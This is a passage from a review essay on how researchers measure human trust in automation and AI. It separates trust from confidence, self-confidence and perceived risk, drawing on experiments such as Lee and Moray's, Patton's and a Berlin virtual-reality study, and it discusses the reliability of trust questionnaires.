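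Repeated trust ratings can show changes that a single rating misses. In *The more you know*, Kraus et al. (2019) found that trust in an automated car dropped after malfunctions and after the car handed control back to the driver, then recovered during driving without errors. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment in which 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, on ten drives over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. The drivers had read about the system's limitations in the manual, but their understanding of how it worked came to leave out the limitations they never met on the road. A high score after the tenth drive may therefore reflect more experience and less caution than a high score at the start.

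A single questionnaire at the end of a session doesn't record how trust changed along the way. Two drivers may both finish with a 5, even if one stayed at 5 throughout and the other fell to 2 after a malfunction and then recovered. The designers would want to know about the second driver's drop. Respondents also have to decide for themselves whether to report their trust now, on average or at its lowest, and two people with identical histories may decide differently.

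Some researchers conclude that trust is not a level at all. In *Trusting as an Emergent*, Hoffman proposes that trusting emerges as people use a system. Chiou and Lee take a relational view in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*. They argue that most research assumes one person supervising one capable machine, and asks what information the machine should provide. When people and AI systems work together on poorly defined tasks, trust also depends on how well each responds to the other. In their view, the smallest unit worth studying is therefore the pair, and a questionnaire for the person covers only the human side.

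The case against a single final rating is strong, but it isn't a reason to stop asking people about their trust. Kraus and colleagues found the drop and recovery by asking repeatedly, and a series of ratings is a reasonable record of how trust changes. However, repeated questions interrupt the task and may make people think about trust when they otherwise wouldn't. A final rating is also adequate for some purposes, such as finding out what drivers think after a test drive. The relational view is harder to put into practice. Chiou and Lee are developing a way to assess how responsive a machine is to its human partner, but they know of no existing instrument that does this.

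Everett and colleagues combine several of these ideas when they describe trust in AI as a "dynamic, context-dependent, and socially embedded process". The social part adds to Hoff and Bashir's layers. For example, people in some countries may report more trust in AI because they trust their government to regulate it. People also trust self-driving cars more for others than for themselves, so their answers to a question about trust in these cars can depend on whom they imagine riding in them.

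### When context makes a score imprecise

Blood pressure varies with context, so doctors ask the patient to sit quietly before a reading. If they want to know how the pressure changes over a day, they take many readings and note the times.

Researchers can account for much of the variation in trust with similar precautions. The gap between the driver's averages of 5.2 and 2.8 disappears once the researcher sorts the ratings by weather. Researchers can remove other ambiguities by recording how long people have used a system and telling them which function to rate. If they skip these steps, the resulting ambiguity is a flaw in the study.

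Context can change what a question about trust means. Balfe and colleagues point out that "reliable" can mean either that a machine doesn't break down or that it makes the right decisions. A signaller whose system never breaks down but handles delays badly could agree or disagree that it is reliable, depending on which meaning they have in mind. If signallers mostly think of breakdowns and laboratory volunteers mostly think of wrong decisions, the two groups have answered different questions, and recording which group gave each answer does not make their scores comparable.

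A questionnaire has measurement invariance if people with the same level of trust give the same answers whichever group they belong to. Without it, comparisons between countries are especially doubtful. One review that Everett and colleagues cite put average trust in AI at 47.39 out of 100 in Spain and 79.80 in Malaysia. They warn that such gaps may partly reflect who took part, how readily people in each country choose high ratings, or a lack of invariance. Their table of twelve trust scales mentions an invariance test for only one, but the table doesn't list every check that researchers have made.

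Doctors can measure blood pressure at rest as a standard condition, but trust has no equivalent. Lee and See's definition requires uncertainty and vulnerability, so a study that made conditions safe and predictable would remove what it was trying to measure. Researchers have to choose the context that matters for the decision they want to inform and include it in the result, for example by reporting trust in lane keeping, in snow, after ten drives.

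## Trust and confidence

Part of Bolton's third premise is that researchers conflate trust with confidence. "Confidence" has at least three meanings in this literature, and confusing trust with each one causes a different mistake. Confidence in a system is an estimate that it will be right. Self-confidence is a person's belief that they can do the task without the system. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann used "confidence" to describe the state of people who expect no harm and consider no alternative.

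### Three meanings of confidence

People can state their confidence in a system as a percentage, but a high percentage doesn't guarantee trust. Suppose a warehouse installs software that times its workers' breaks. A packer may be almost certain that it records every break to the second and still not trust it. Lee and See's definition of trust requires the attitude that a system will help a person achieve her own goals, and this software serves only the packer's employer. A chemist, however, may trust a program that proposes new drugs while expecting nine in ten of its proposals to fail, because she needs only one good one.

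Self-confidence is a person's confidence in their own ability rather than in the machine. An experienced bookkeeper may trust her accounting software and be just as sure that she could do the books by hand, while a new colleague may distrust both the software and his own arithmetic. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, reviewed 83 papers and found only ten that measured how well participants thought they could do the task. They recommend that studies of trust in AI assess self-confidence too.

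Luhmann's sense of trust is the least familiar. *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (Luhmann, 2000) distinguishes it from confidence. People on a Sunday walk are confident that no car will leave the road and hit them. They ignore the possibility because it is rare and they wouldn't know what else to do. Trust begins when someone takes a risk they could have avoided, for example by buying a used car or leaving a babysitter alone in their home. If the car turns out to be bad, the buyer regrets the choice, whereas a walker who was hit would blame someone else.

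Luhmann distinguishes confidence, which is relying on something without considering alternatives, from trust, which is choosing it over alternatives despite the risk. An office worker who steps into an automatic lift without a thought has confidence but not trust, while a patient who worries for a week about a surgical robot, considers a human surgeon and then chooses the robot has trust but not confidence. Luhmann says the distinction does not depend on probability. If the office worker reads about a lift accident, thinks about the stairs and takes the lift anyway, she has moved from confidence to trust, even though she now thinks the lift is less safe.

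Later writers have changed the distinction slightly. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (Peters and Visser, 2023) follows Mayer and his co-authors in saying that a person who recognises no risk has confidence, not trust. Vereschak and colleagues apply the word "confidence" to situations without vulnerability, such as a patient with a mild illness who accepts a harmless treatment. Luhmann's walker is extremely vulnerable to a passing car, so he has confidence by Luhmann's definition but not by theirs. In experiments, volunteers with nothing to lose can show only confidence as Vereschak and colleagues define it, while volunteers who have a lot to lose but never consider an alternative show confidence as Luhmann defines it.

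### Trust minus self-confidence

Of the three, self-confidence matters most in practice because it helps explain when people switch automation on. The main evidence comes from Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, and the 1994 article of the same name that he wrote with Moray. Operators ran a simulated pasteurising plant and could run each of three controllers automatically or by hand. They also rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. In general, they used the automation when their trust exceeded their self-confidence and otherwise worked by hand.

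A statistical model based on the two ratings accounted for 61 to 87 per cent of the variation in how much operators used the three controllers. The model also included each operator's previous behaviour and bias towards manual or automatic control, so only part of that result is due to the ratings.

The rule has an awkward consequence for trust scores. Two people rate their trust and their self-confidence from 0 to 100:

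| | Trust | Self-confidence | Trust minus self-confidence | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 70 | 80 | −10 | Works by hand |
| Person B | 50 | 30 | +20 | Uses the automation |

Person B trusts the automation less than Person A does but uses it more, so a researcher who had only the trust scores would wrongly expect A to use it more. Trust scores alone can also hide changes in use over time. If Person A spends six months away from the job and comes back with a self-confidence of 60, trust minus self-confidence becomes +10 and A starts to use the automation, although A's trust is still 70.

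Person A does trust the automation more, and the score of 70 measures that correctly. The mistake is to treat the score as a prediction of whether A will use the automation.

The subtraction also depends on two questionable assumptions: that a point of trust is worth exactly as much as a point of self-confidence, and that people switch from one method to the other when the difference is zero.

### Patton's three experiments

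Some early studies of this kind were small and some varied many things at once, which left room for doubt. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, tested the idea again in three larger or simpler experiments. In each, participants tried a task with and without automation before choosing whether to switch it on.

The first experiment simulated a warehouse. Patton recruited 155 students and excluded five. Participants watched a truck fill with packages and had three seconds to dispatch it once it was full, while also matching four-letter package codes. The automation displayed "DISPATCH" over the truck when it classified the truck as full, and made two errors in 15 trials. Participants chose once for the easy version of the task and once for the hard version, which used codes that looked alike.

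Participants chose the automation 55 per cent of the time in the easy version and 60 per cent in the hard one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those who never chose it trusted it less than the others did. Trust did not distinguish people who chose it once from people who chose it twice, but self-confidence did, as did the difference between the trust and self-confidence ratings.

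The same data cast doubt on zero as the switching point. On a ten-point scale, average self-confidence was about one point higher than average trust, so the rule suggests that most participants should have worked by hand, but they chose the automation more than half the time. Something besides the two ratings also affected their choices. Participants who had first done the task by hand chose the automation 65 per cent of the time, against 51 per cent for those who had started with the automation, though the average difference between trust and self-confidence was nearly identical in the two groups.

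Patton asked for the ratings after participants had made their choices, to avoid prompting them to think about trust. This was sensible, but the choices may then have influenced the ratings. For example, someone who has just spent a block of trials working by hand has a reason to report that they are good at it.

In the second experiment, 50 people recruited online had to find the one hostile ship among 5, 10, 15 or 20 on a screen. The hostile ship either chased the participant's own ship or copied its movements. An automated aid highlighted suspects and was right 74 per cent of the time on average. It raised accuracy from 26 to 43 per cent, yet people who did badly without it were no more likely to switch it on. Use of the aid correlated with trust at 0.25 and with the difference between trust and self-confidence at 0.27. Neither correlation was significant at the usual level (the second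 had a p-value of 0.06), so this experiment supports the rule less firmly than Patton's discussion of it suggests. Some participants with high trust and low self-confidence never used the aid.

The third experiment used the same task with 2, 15 or 28 ships and kept 86 of 90 participants. Patton tried to change how difficult 15 ships seemed by showing some people 2 ships first and others 28, but both groups found 15 ships about equally difficult. The group that began with 2 ships produced the clearest evidence in the dissertation. Between 2 and 15 ships, its average trust barely changed, from 3.20 to 3.21 on a five-point scale, while its self-confidence fell from 3.31 to 2.43. Its use of the aid rose from 45 per cent to about 70 per cent. A researcher who had measured only trust would have seen this rise without a change in trust that could explain it. The extra ships may also have affected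 use directly, since the number of ships predicted use even after Patton took self-confidence into account.

In the third experiment, use correlated with trust at 0.12, with self-confidence at −0.28 and with the difference between the two at 0.32. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it explains, so trust explained about 1 per cent of the variation in use, self-confidence 8 per cent and the difference 10 per cent. The difference was only slightly better than self-confidence alone, and it left 90 per cent of the variation unexplained.

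Patton's results also give some reason not to weight trust and self-confidence equally. In a model that included perceived workload and difficulty, the odds of using the aid rose by a factor of about 1.5 with each extra point of trust and fell by a factor of about 1.7 with each extra point of self-confidence, a somewhat larger effect. When Patton added the number of ships to the model, trust no longer predicted use, but self-confidence still did.

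Difference scores can also be less reliable than the ratings they come from, because subtracting one noisy rating from another combines the noise of both and removes whatever real variation they share. In the second experiment, trust and self-confidence correlated at 0.32. If 80 per cent of the variation in each rating were real and the two varied equally, the share of real variation in the difference would be (0.80 − 0.32) ÷ (1 − 0.32), or about 71 per cent. Patton tried to avoid the problem by asking people directly whether the automation was better at the task than they were, and whether they were better than the automation. The combined answers correlated with use at only 0.24, a weaker correlation than the difference score's.

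### An experiment in which self-confidence did not matter

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) found almost the reverse in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. Eighty students sorted intact products from faulty ones, first alone and then with an alarm system that labelled each product. The labels were right 90 per cent of the time for half the students, which was better than they could do alone, and 70 per cent of the time for the rest, which the experimenters intended to be worse. The students rated their trust and their confidence on matching five-point scales.

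Students who trusted the system more relied on it more, but their confidence in their own decisions did not affect how much they relied on it. The rule also predicts that students with the weaker system would ignore it, but they didn't. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that the students treated the task as teamwork and gave the system a share of the decisions without considering whether they or the system would decide better.

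Patton suggests that the type of decision explains the conflict. Students in the alarm experiment couldn't switch the system off and only decided how far to follow each label, whereas Patton's participants decided whether to have any help. This is plausible, because choosing between two methods more or less forces a person to compare them, while someone who already has the machine's answer can be influenced by it a little without comparing anything. But no experiment described here varied the type of decision while keeping the task the same, so the explanation is still a guess. So far, the difference between trust and self-confidence seems to be a moderate predictor of whether people switch automation on, but it is doubtful that it predicts whether they follow its advice.

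### Whether trust is anything more than confidence in the system

Trust is clearly different from self-confidence, but it is harder to say how it differs from confidence in the system. A sceptic could argue that "trust" is just another name for an estimated probability of success, and Lee and Moray's rule gives this argument some support. An operator who wants only to get the task right, and for whom a mistake is equally bad whether she or the machine makes it, should use whichever method is more likely to succeed. If she gives the machine a probability *p* of success and herself a probability *q*, she should use the machine when *p* − *q* is greater than zero. This is Lee and Moray's rule, with *p* in place of trust and *q* in place of self-confidence. Person B, who might give the machine a 50 per cent chance and themselves 30, needs only these two estimates to decide.

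Muir and Moray found that operators based their trust ratings mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Researchers also sometimes treat confidence in a system as trust in it. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams performing one-to-one face matching tasks* (2024) describes an experiment that inferred trust from people's favourable beliefs about what a face-matching system could do, but acknowledges that they weren't asked about trust. Some trust questionnaires include a question about whether people are confident in the system.

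Defenders of trust as a separate concept can argue that trust depends partly on a system's purpose. The packer thinks the break-timing software is accurate but distrusts it because of what it is for. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) allows for such cases by describing trust in an AI model as trust that a stated or unstated contract will hold. The contract might require a system to keep its users' data private, for example, which is unrelated to how often its answers are right. Everett and colleagues also found that people who think killer drones are more moral tend to trust them more, which seems to be a similar case.

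The sceptic can fairly reply that trust might simply be the packer's estimate of how likely the software is to be good for them. The packer thinks this is unlikely, but thinks the software is likely to record their breaks correctly. Their doubt about its purpose therefore shows that trust is not an estimate of accuracy, though it could still be an estimate of something broader.

Vulnerability might also distinguish trust from an estimate of reliability. Luhmann argues that people need trust only when the possible damage is greater than the advantage they seek, and that otherwise they are just calculating. Someone can believe that a parcel-sorting robot and a surgical robot will each succeed 99 times in 100, yet only the surgical robot seems to require trust. The sceptic can explain this case by calculation too. A person who weighs gains against losses in the ordinary way should accept a 99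 per cent chance of success as long as the harm from a failure is less than 99 times the benefit of a success. The decision then depends on the stakes and the estimate, and the sceptic needs no third quantity called trust.

The strongest reply is that people can be equally confident in a system and still differ in how much they check it. Suppose two bookkeepers believe that their software reads 98 invoices in 100 correctly. One compares every total with the original, and the other files them unread. If checking takes them equally long and an error would hurt them equally, neither the estimate nor the stakes can explain the difference, but Nguyen's idea of trust as an unquestioning attitude can. If the first bookkeeper were merely more conscientious, as the sceptic might say, she should check her human colleagues' work just as often. If she checks only the software's work, she has an attitude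 to the software that her 98 per cent estimate doesn't capture.

Lee and See rightly add that people form trust through feelings and comparisons as well as analysis. But this does not distinguish trust from a probability estimate, which people form in the same ways. Someone who has just read about a plane crash, for example, may give a higher estimate of the risk of flying.

### Ratings that come apart

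In several experiments, separate ratings of trust and confidence did not rise and fall together, which suggests that the two are different. However, most of these experiments asked about people's confidence in themselves or their decisions, not in the system.

*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias of an Automated Target Recognition System on Trust and Reliance Behavior* reports that participants who learned about the system's bias trusted it more than those who did not. The number of false alarms the system gave had no significant effect on trust. Confidence followed a different pattern from trust and was lowest in the first round without automation. It was also lower with the system that gave many false alarms than in the later round without automation.

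Dechant, Poeller and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the relationship between subjective trust, confidence measurements, and mouse trajectory characteristics*, asked 146 people to judge whether tweets were offensive while an AI suggested an answer. After each tweet, participants rated their trust in the AI and their confidence in their own decision. Participants' average ratings for the two questions correlated at only 0.20. Since participants had already seen the AI's suggestion, their confidence may have come partly from the AI agreeing with them, which would tend to raise the correlation. The low figure is good evidence that the two questions measure different things, but it is consistent with the view that trust is the same as confidence in the AI.

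A trust rating can also fail to follow the machine's performance. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence in Dynamically Reliable Automation* (2025), participants received immediate feedback while the automation's reliability changed from block to block. Their results rose and fell with the automation's reliability, but trust declined in both groups whether reliability rose or fell. We cannot tell from the ratings whether trust was a poor estimate of success or not an estimate of it at all.

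*Can I Get a Second Opinion?* (Hass, 2019) addressed the disputed distinction more directly by measuring trust and confidence in the automation separately in a medical screening task. Confidence mediated at least part of the statistical link between people's trust before the task and their use of the automation. This fits the sceptic's view fairly well, because trust seems to have affected use partly by making people expect the system to be right. The result is not decisive, because people rated their trust before they had any experience of the task.

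A more direct test would be to ask people for a trust rating and a percentage estimate of the system's accuracy at the same moment, and record how often they checked its work. If the trust rating predicted checking among people who gave the same percentage and had the same amount to lose, it would be measuring something the percentage doesn't. If it didn't, researchers could ask for the percentage alone, which they could compare directly with how often the system is right.

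## Trust and perceived risk

Bolton also claims, as part of the third premise, that researchers conflate trust with perceived risk. This claim is harder to judge than the one about confidence, because most definitions of trust already mention risk or vulnerability. Researchers therefore intend some connection between the two, but they disagree about what it is.

### Four roles for risk

Some writers treat risk as a precondition of trust. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, and a person with nothing to lose isn't vulnerable. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* makes explicit that the user must think a bad outcome is possible and mind if it happens. For example, a loan officer can trust an AI credit score only if she knows that it could be wrong and would regret lending to someone who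 defaults.

Other researchers treat perceived risk as a cause of lower trust. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 people to five groups. One group saw only a standard disclaimer. The other four read cards about the risks of large language models, either in general or in health, with or without an explanation of how the risks arise. Everyone then watched an AI system respond to five health requests and rated their trust in such systems for health information. The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, and the health-specific cards lowered it further, but they did not make people more confident about when to rely on the AI. This is good evidence that a warning can lower a trust rating. However, the cards described faults in the AI, so readers may simply have learned that it was less accurate than they had thought.

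Distrust may also lead people to see a system as risky. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), a study of AI decision support in finance, relates perceived risk to cognitive and emotional trust. It acknowledges that ratings of trust and perceived risk may vary together without trust causing the differences in perceived risk. Researchers have asked about the direction of influence for decades. In *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, for instance, Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues set out to replicate a study from 2000.

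Finally, risk may change what people do without changing their trust. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) says people decide whether to rely on an AI system by weighing their attitude to it against the perceived risk. For example, a driver who trusts her navigation app may still take her usual route when being late would have serious consequences, because she knows how long that route takes.

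Researchers have to choose among these roles before they can interpret their data. Suppose a company asks people how much they trust its driverless taxis and how risky they think the taxis are, then counts how often each person rides in one. Trust correlates with use at 0.30, perceived risk correlates with use at −0.50, and the two ratings correlate with each other at −0.60. A regression that includes both ratings estimates the effect of each while holding the other constant. The standardised coefficient for trust is (0.30 − 0.60 × 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.60²), which is zero.

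The correlations alone cannot show how perceived risk and trust are related. If perceived risk causes distrust, the zero suggests that trust has no effect on use. People who think the taxis are dangerous would both distrust and avoid them, and a campaign that raised trust without changing perceived risk would not attract more passengers. If distrust causes perceived risk, the zero suggests that trust affects use only by making the taxis seem safer, and its full effect is 0.30. If risk is a condition of trust, the analyst should first remove everyone who saw no risk, which could change all three correlations. If risk is a separate influence, something else must explain the correlation of −0.60 between the ratings, perhaps overlap between the questions.

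### Risk in the situation and risk in the system

In *The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust*, Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker (2022) reduce the confusion by distinguishing two kinds of perceived risk and a personality trait. Situational risk is how dangerous the circumstances seem, regardless of which system a person uses. Relational risk is how dangerous relying on a particular system seems. Risk-taking propensity is a person's general inclination to take risks.

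On an icy mountain road, a driver faces high situational risk even if she steers the car herself. If she suspects that the lane-keeping system cannot cope with ice, she also perceives high relational risk. Her brother may agree with her about the road and the system but switch it on anyway because he enjoys taking chances.

Stuck and her co-authors found only limited research on risk and trust in automation. They concluded from it that perceived situational risk affects whether people rely on a system, and that perceived relational risk has a strong negative relationship with trust. But someone who says that a car's automation is likely to cause a crash has more or less said that they don't trust it. The strong negative correlation may therefore mean only that researchers asked the same question in two ways, by asking whether the system would help and whether it would do harm.

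For the same reason, a trust score that falls when relational risk rises is working as intended. Bolton's criticism is more serious for situational risk. If a driver's score falls only because the road has a steeper drop beside it, the score counts an increase in danger as a loss of trust.

In practice the two risks are hard to vary separately. *No Risk No Trust* (2019) describes two studies of automated driving. In the first, people's judgements of risk in nine driving scenarios depended on the type of traffic and on whether other vehicles behaved abnormally. The second varied the risk of the situation and what participants read about the automation's reliability. Trust was highest, and relational risk lowest, when people had read that the system was highly reliable and when they drove in a low-risk situation.

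These drivers did not necessarily confuse danger with distrust. Heavy traffic and erratic vehicles make a crash more likely partly because they are difficult for an automated car to handle, so a sensible driver should expect the automation to do worse there. A steep drop beside the road makes the consequences of a mistake worse without making the car more likely to make one. To show whether trust ratings respond to danger alone, an experiment has to make errors more harmful while leaving the system's task unchanged.

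### The same belief and opposite behaviour

A change in the cost of an error can reverse a person's behaviour even if her opinion of the system stays the same. Suppose a small firm uses an AI system to fill in order forms. The office manager believes it gets 95 per cent of them right. Checking a form costs £1 of her time and catches every error.

A mistake in an order for stationery costs £10. If she doesn't check the form, her expected loss is 5 per cent of £10, or £0.50. Checking costs £1, so she sends the form as it is. A mistake in an order for machine parts costs £100, which raises her expected loss to £5, so she checks. The break-even point is a mistake that costs £1 ÷ 0.05, or £20, and she checks only when a mistake would cost more than that.

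An observer who treats checking as a sign of distrust would say that the manager trusts the system with stationery but not with machine parts, although she thinks it is right 95 per cent of the time with both. The observer could make the same mistake when comparing people. Suppose a colleague thinks the system is right 98 per cent of the time but orders only machine parts. His expected loss is £2 per form, and he checks every one. Because he checks a larger share of his forms than the manager does, the observer would say that he trusts the system less, although he thinks it is more accurate.

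People seem to check more when more depends on the answer. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of 192 users of large language models, found that they often verified outputs that mattered to them professionally or personally but usually accepted answers to everyday questions without checking. The study relied on users' own accounts, and people may remember being more careful than they were.

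The calculation leaves out risk-taking propensity, because it assumes that the manager cares only about average losses. A cautious manager might pay £1 to avoid a 5 per cent chance of losing £10, just as people buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average. The calculation also assumes that checking catches every error. If it catches only a quarter of them, the break-even cost of an error rises from £20 to £1 ÷ (0.05 × 0.25), or £80.

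The same ambiguity appears in driving. *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation* (2022) recorded how people in automated cars reacted when other vehicles merged and braked ahead of them. Braking was an effective indicator of high perceived risk and low trust. An engineer who sees only that a driver braked therefore cannot tell whether the driver doubted the automation or thought the situation left no room for even a small mistake.

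### What happens when experimenters raise the stakes

A team of psychologists in Berlin came close to testing the order-form example, using danger instead of money. Their 65 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and had to walk along a ramp, either half a metre or 70 metres above the ground, to reset equipment on a tall mast. They first had to diagnose the atmospheric conditions and apply the right protective coating. With the wrong coating, the ramp cracked, and anyone who didn't get back in time experienced a virtual fall.

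For 34 of the participants, an automated system gave a complete diagnosis, which they could verify by opening the instrument readings. For the other 31, the system only narrowed down the possibilities, so they had to consult the readings. Both systems were always right, but the experimenters told participants only that the system was very reliable and that they should always verify its diagnosis. Every participant worked at both heights.

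Participants rated the 70-metre ramp as clearly riskier, but their trust ratings did not differ detectably between the heights, either on a questionnaire or on a single 0-to-100 question. Participants who received a complete diagnosis nevertheless checked more of the readings at 70 metres than at half a metre. The difference was modest, but it is what the order-form example predicts, since people rated the system about the same and checked it more when a mistake could hurt them. The Berlin team calls a lack of checking "trust behaviour", which could lead readers to think trust was lower at 70 metres.

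Higher stakes do not always make people more careful. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) asked people to diagnose an invented bone disease from images of block-shaped creatures, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was right on 28 of 40 images. The 24 participants in the low-stakes group read that the disease was mild and that they could earn a £1.50 bonus. The 28 in the high-stakes group read that it was life-threatening and that they could earn £4.50, with a higher accuracy target.

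Median trust was 3.38 in both groups. The high-stakes group took longer over its decisions when it had the AI's advice, but it made more wrong diagnoses on the images that the AI got wrong. The larger bonus should have discouraged participants from copying the AI, because it began to shrink below 90 per cent accuracy and fell to zero at 75 per cent, and someone who copied the AI every time would have scored 70 per cent.

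Johnson's result may differ from the one in Berlin because Johnson's participants had a poorer way to check the AI. Participants on the virtual ramp could open readings that settled the matter, whereas Johnson's could only look again at a difficult image, which doesn't help much if they can't tell what it shows. Johnson similarly suggests that uncertain people under pressure may defer to the AI, perhaps because this lets them share the responsibility. Johnson's sample was small, though, and both groups gave the task a median importance of 5 out of 5, so the high-stakes group may not have felt that more was at stake.

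Higher risk can also lead people to rely more on a machine when the alternative looks worse. Perkins and colleagues (2010) found that people relied less on an automated route planner when a story about hazards made the journey riskier. But when Lyons and Stokes had 40 people choose a military convoy route using an automated map and a human adviser, participants followed the map more when the risk was high. In the high-risk trials, however, the adviser always recommended a route that conflicted with the record of past attacks, so participants may have followed the map because the adviser seemed wrong.

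The apparent conflict also reflects two uses of the word "risk". In the order-form example, the danger comes from accepting the system's output, so more risk means less reliance. Wisniewski and her co-authors use "perceived risk" for the harm that might occur without the AI. A driver who hears that an accident has blocked her usual road perceives more risk in this sense and has more reason to follow the navigation system. The hypothesis that "risk reduces reliance" is therefore incomplete until the researcher specifies which option is risky.

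*In Automation We Trust?*, by Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, used the convoy task and measured trust directly, which Lyons and Stokes had not done. The study did not vary risk, although it is sometimes grouped with experiments on risk. Each student answered a single question about how risky the situation was after choosing a route. Students who saw more risk trusted the human adviser more (a standardised coefficient of 0.23), but perceived risk did not predict trust in the map. Because the question came at the end, either perceived risk or trust could have influenced the other. Danger may lead people to prefer a human adviser, or people who believe an intelligence officer's advice may come to see the mission as more dangerous.

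Other attempts to find an effect of danger on trust ratings have been inconclusive. Satterfield's two experiments in *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation* gave mixed results on whether trust falls as risk rises, although trust did fall after people saw the automation fail in training. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) tested whether the stakes changed how people's judgements of AI financial advice, such as its overall quality, predicted their trust and their intention to rely on it. It found no statistically significant change for either. The test concerned what people base their trust on, so the level of trust could still differ between high and low stakes.

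These experiments suggest that making errors more serious has little consistent effect on trust ratings. Evidence that a system is unreliable, such as a failure during training or a card that lists its faults, lowers them more consistently. Similarly, in the simulator experiment, missed alarms affected trust but bad weather did not. Situational risk therefore seems to distort trust ratings less than Bolton's premise suggests, though it causes more problems when researchers infer trust from behaviour.

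### Whether people with nothing to lose can show trust

If trust requires risk, many laboratory studies may not have measured trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* says that researchers who ask people whether they trust a model in a trivial task learn about neither trust nor trustworthiness. For instance, a volunteer who already knows the answer doesn't depend on the AI.

The paper applies this standard to seven sets of language tasks that researchers use to study whether people can understand AI models. A task meets the standard if it takes a person considerable effort, with a few minutes' reading as a rough threshold, and if an error could have an undesirable result. Only two or three of the seven meet both conditions. One is reading a clinical trial report to find out whether the treatment worked.

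Experimenters usually create risk by giving participants something to lose. They cannot ethically expose people to serious harm, so they use money, points, a longer session or a simulated danger. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey, Bliss and colleagues, 2017) suggests that even a small penalty can matter. In its experiment, 88 participants flew a simulated aircraft while responding to an alarm system that was right either 90 or 60 per cent of the time. The experimenters told half of them, the high-risk group, that poor performance would mean a longer session without extra pay.

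Chancey and his co-authors then asked whether trust ratings could explain the link between the alarm system's errors and people's behaviour. In the high-risk group, the ratings partly explained it. More false alarms went with lower ratings on some aspects of trust, and these lower ratings went with changes in how people responded to the system. The researchers found no such pattern in the low-risk group. Chancey's dissertation on the same experiment, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), proposes that trust affects behaviour in this way only if people face a clear choice about depending on the system and recognise the risk.

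This result gives some support to both sides. Critics of laboratory studies can point out that trust ratings did not help to explain behaviour when people had nothing to lose, while experimenters can reply that the threat of a longer session was enough to change that. Neither side should rely too heavily on the result, because each risk group had only about 44 people, and finding a path in one group but not the other is weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference between them.

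An added penalty works only if participants notice it. The Berlin team asked people how risky the ramp felt and found a large difference between the heights. The simulated danger was therefore convincing, although it became less so as people got used to it. Johnson asked two groups how important they thought the task was and found no difference. Without such a question, a researcher who finds that stakes had no effect cannot tell whether people ignored the risk in their decisions or never felt it.

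The objection may apply less to laboratory ratings than to laboratory behaviour. The Berlin participants gave much the same trust ratings at half a metre as at 70 metres. A safe setting may therefore be adequate for studying how people would rate a system under more dangerous conditions, though it would be a poor one for studying how often they would check it.

A critic could argue that if ratings stay the same when the danger rises, they may measure only how well participants think the system works, rather than trust. Whether that follows depends on the definition of trust, as it did for the nurse who moved to a more dangerous ward. An unchanged rating is a doubtful measure of trust as Mayer defines it, a willingness to be vulnerable, but it is consistent with Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude. A participant could reasonably think that the automation was just as likely to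 help her at 70 metres as at half a metre, but check its diagnosis more carefully at 70 metres because she was afraid of falling.

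## What trust questionnaires measure

The meaning of trust ratings, including those from the virtual ramp, depends partly on the questions people answered. Most trust scores come from a trust scale, a questionnaire of short statements, called items, such as "The system is dependable". People rate how far each item applies, often from 1 to 7, and researchers average the ratings.

### Reliability and validity

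To build a scale, researchers usually define the concept they want to measure, write more items than they need, and have many people answer them. They then use factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. Each group suggests a common influence, or factor, behind the answers. They drop items that fit no factor and test the rest on new people.

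Bathroom scales that always read three kilograms too high are reliable, because their readings are consistent, but the readings are not valid measurements of weight. In a questionnaire, reliability usually means that the answers to items on the same subject agree with each other. The standard statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items that vary equally and have an average correlation of *r*, it is:

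α = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Adding items to a questionnaire raises its alpha even if the new items are no better than the old ones. When the average correlation between items is 0.55, three items have an alpha of 0.79 and twelve have an alpha of 0.94. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023), a review of trust questionnaires, recommends an alpha above 0.7 for an experimental scale and above 0.8 for an established one. It also recommends keeping alpha below 0.95, because a higher figure suggests that several items are the same question.

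A scale can have a high alpha and still measure more than one thing. Suppose a twelve-item scale has six items about trust and six about the weather. Items on the same topic correlate with each other at 0.8, and items on different topics do not correlate at all. The average correlation over all 66 pairs is 0.36, and the scale's alpha is 0.87.

Validity is harder to establish because researchers have no direct measure of trust to compare the score with, so they rely on indirect evidence. A valid trust score should correlate with measures of related things (convergent validity), differ from measures of distinct things (discriminant validity) and predict what trust should predict (predictive validity). Discriminant validity is the closest of these to what Bolton means by selectivity.

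### How Jian and colleagues derived twelve items

Razin and Feigh reviewed 173 experiments and found that 21.7 per cent used the same trust scale, more than used any other. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues published the scale in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), a US Air Force report that became a journal article in 2000. They wanted to start from the way people use the word "trust" rather than from a theory of trust, as earlier questionnaires had.

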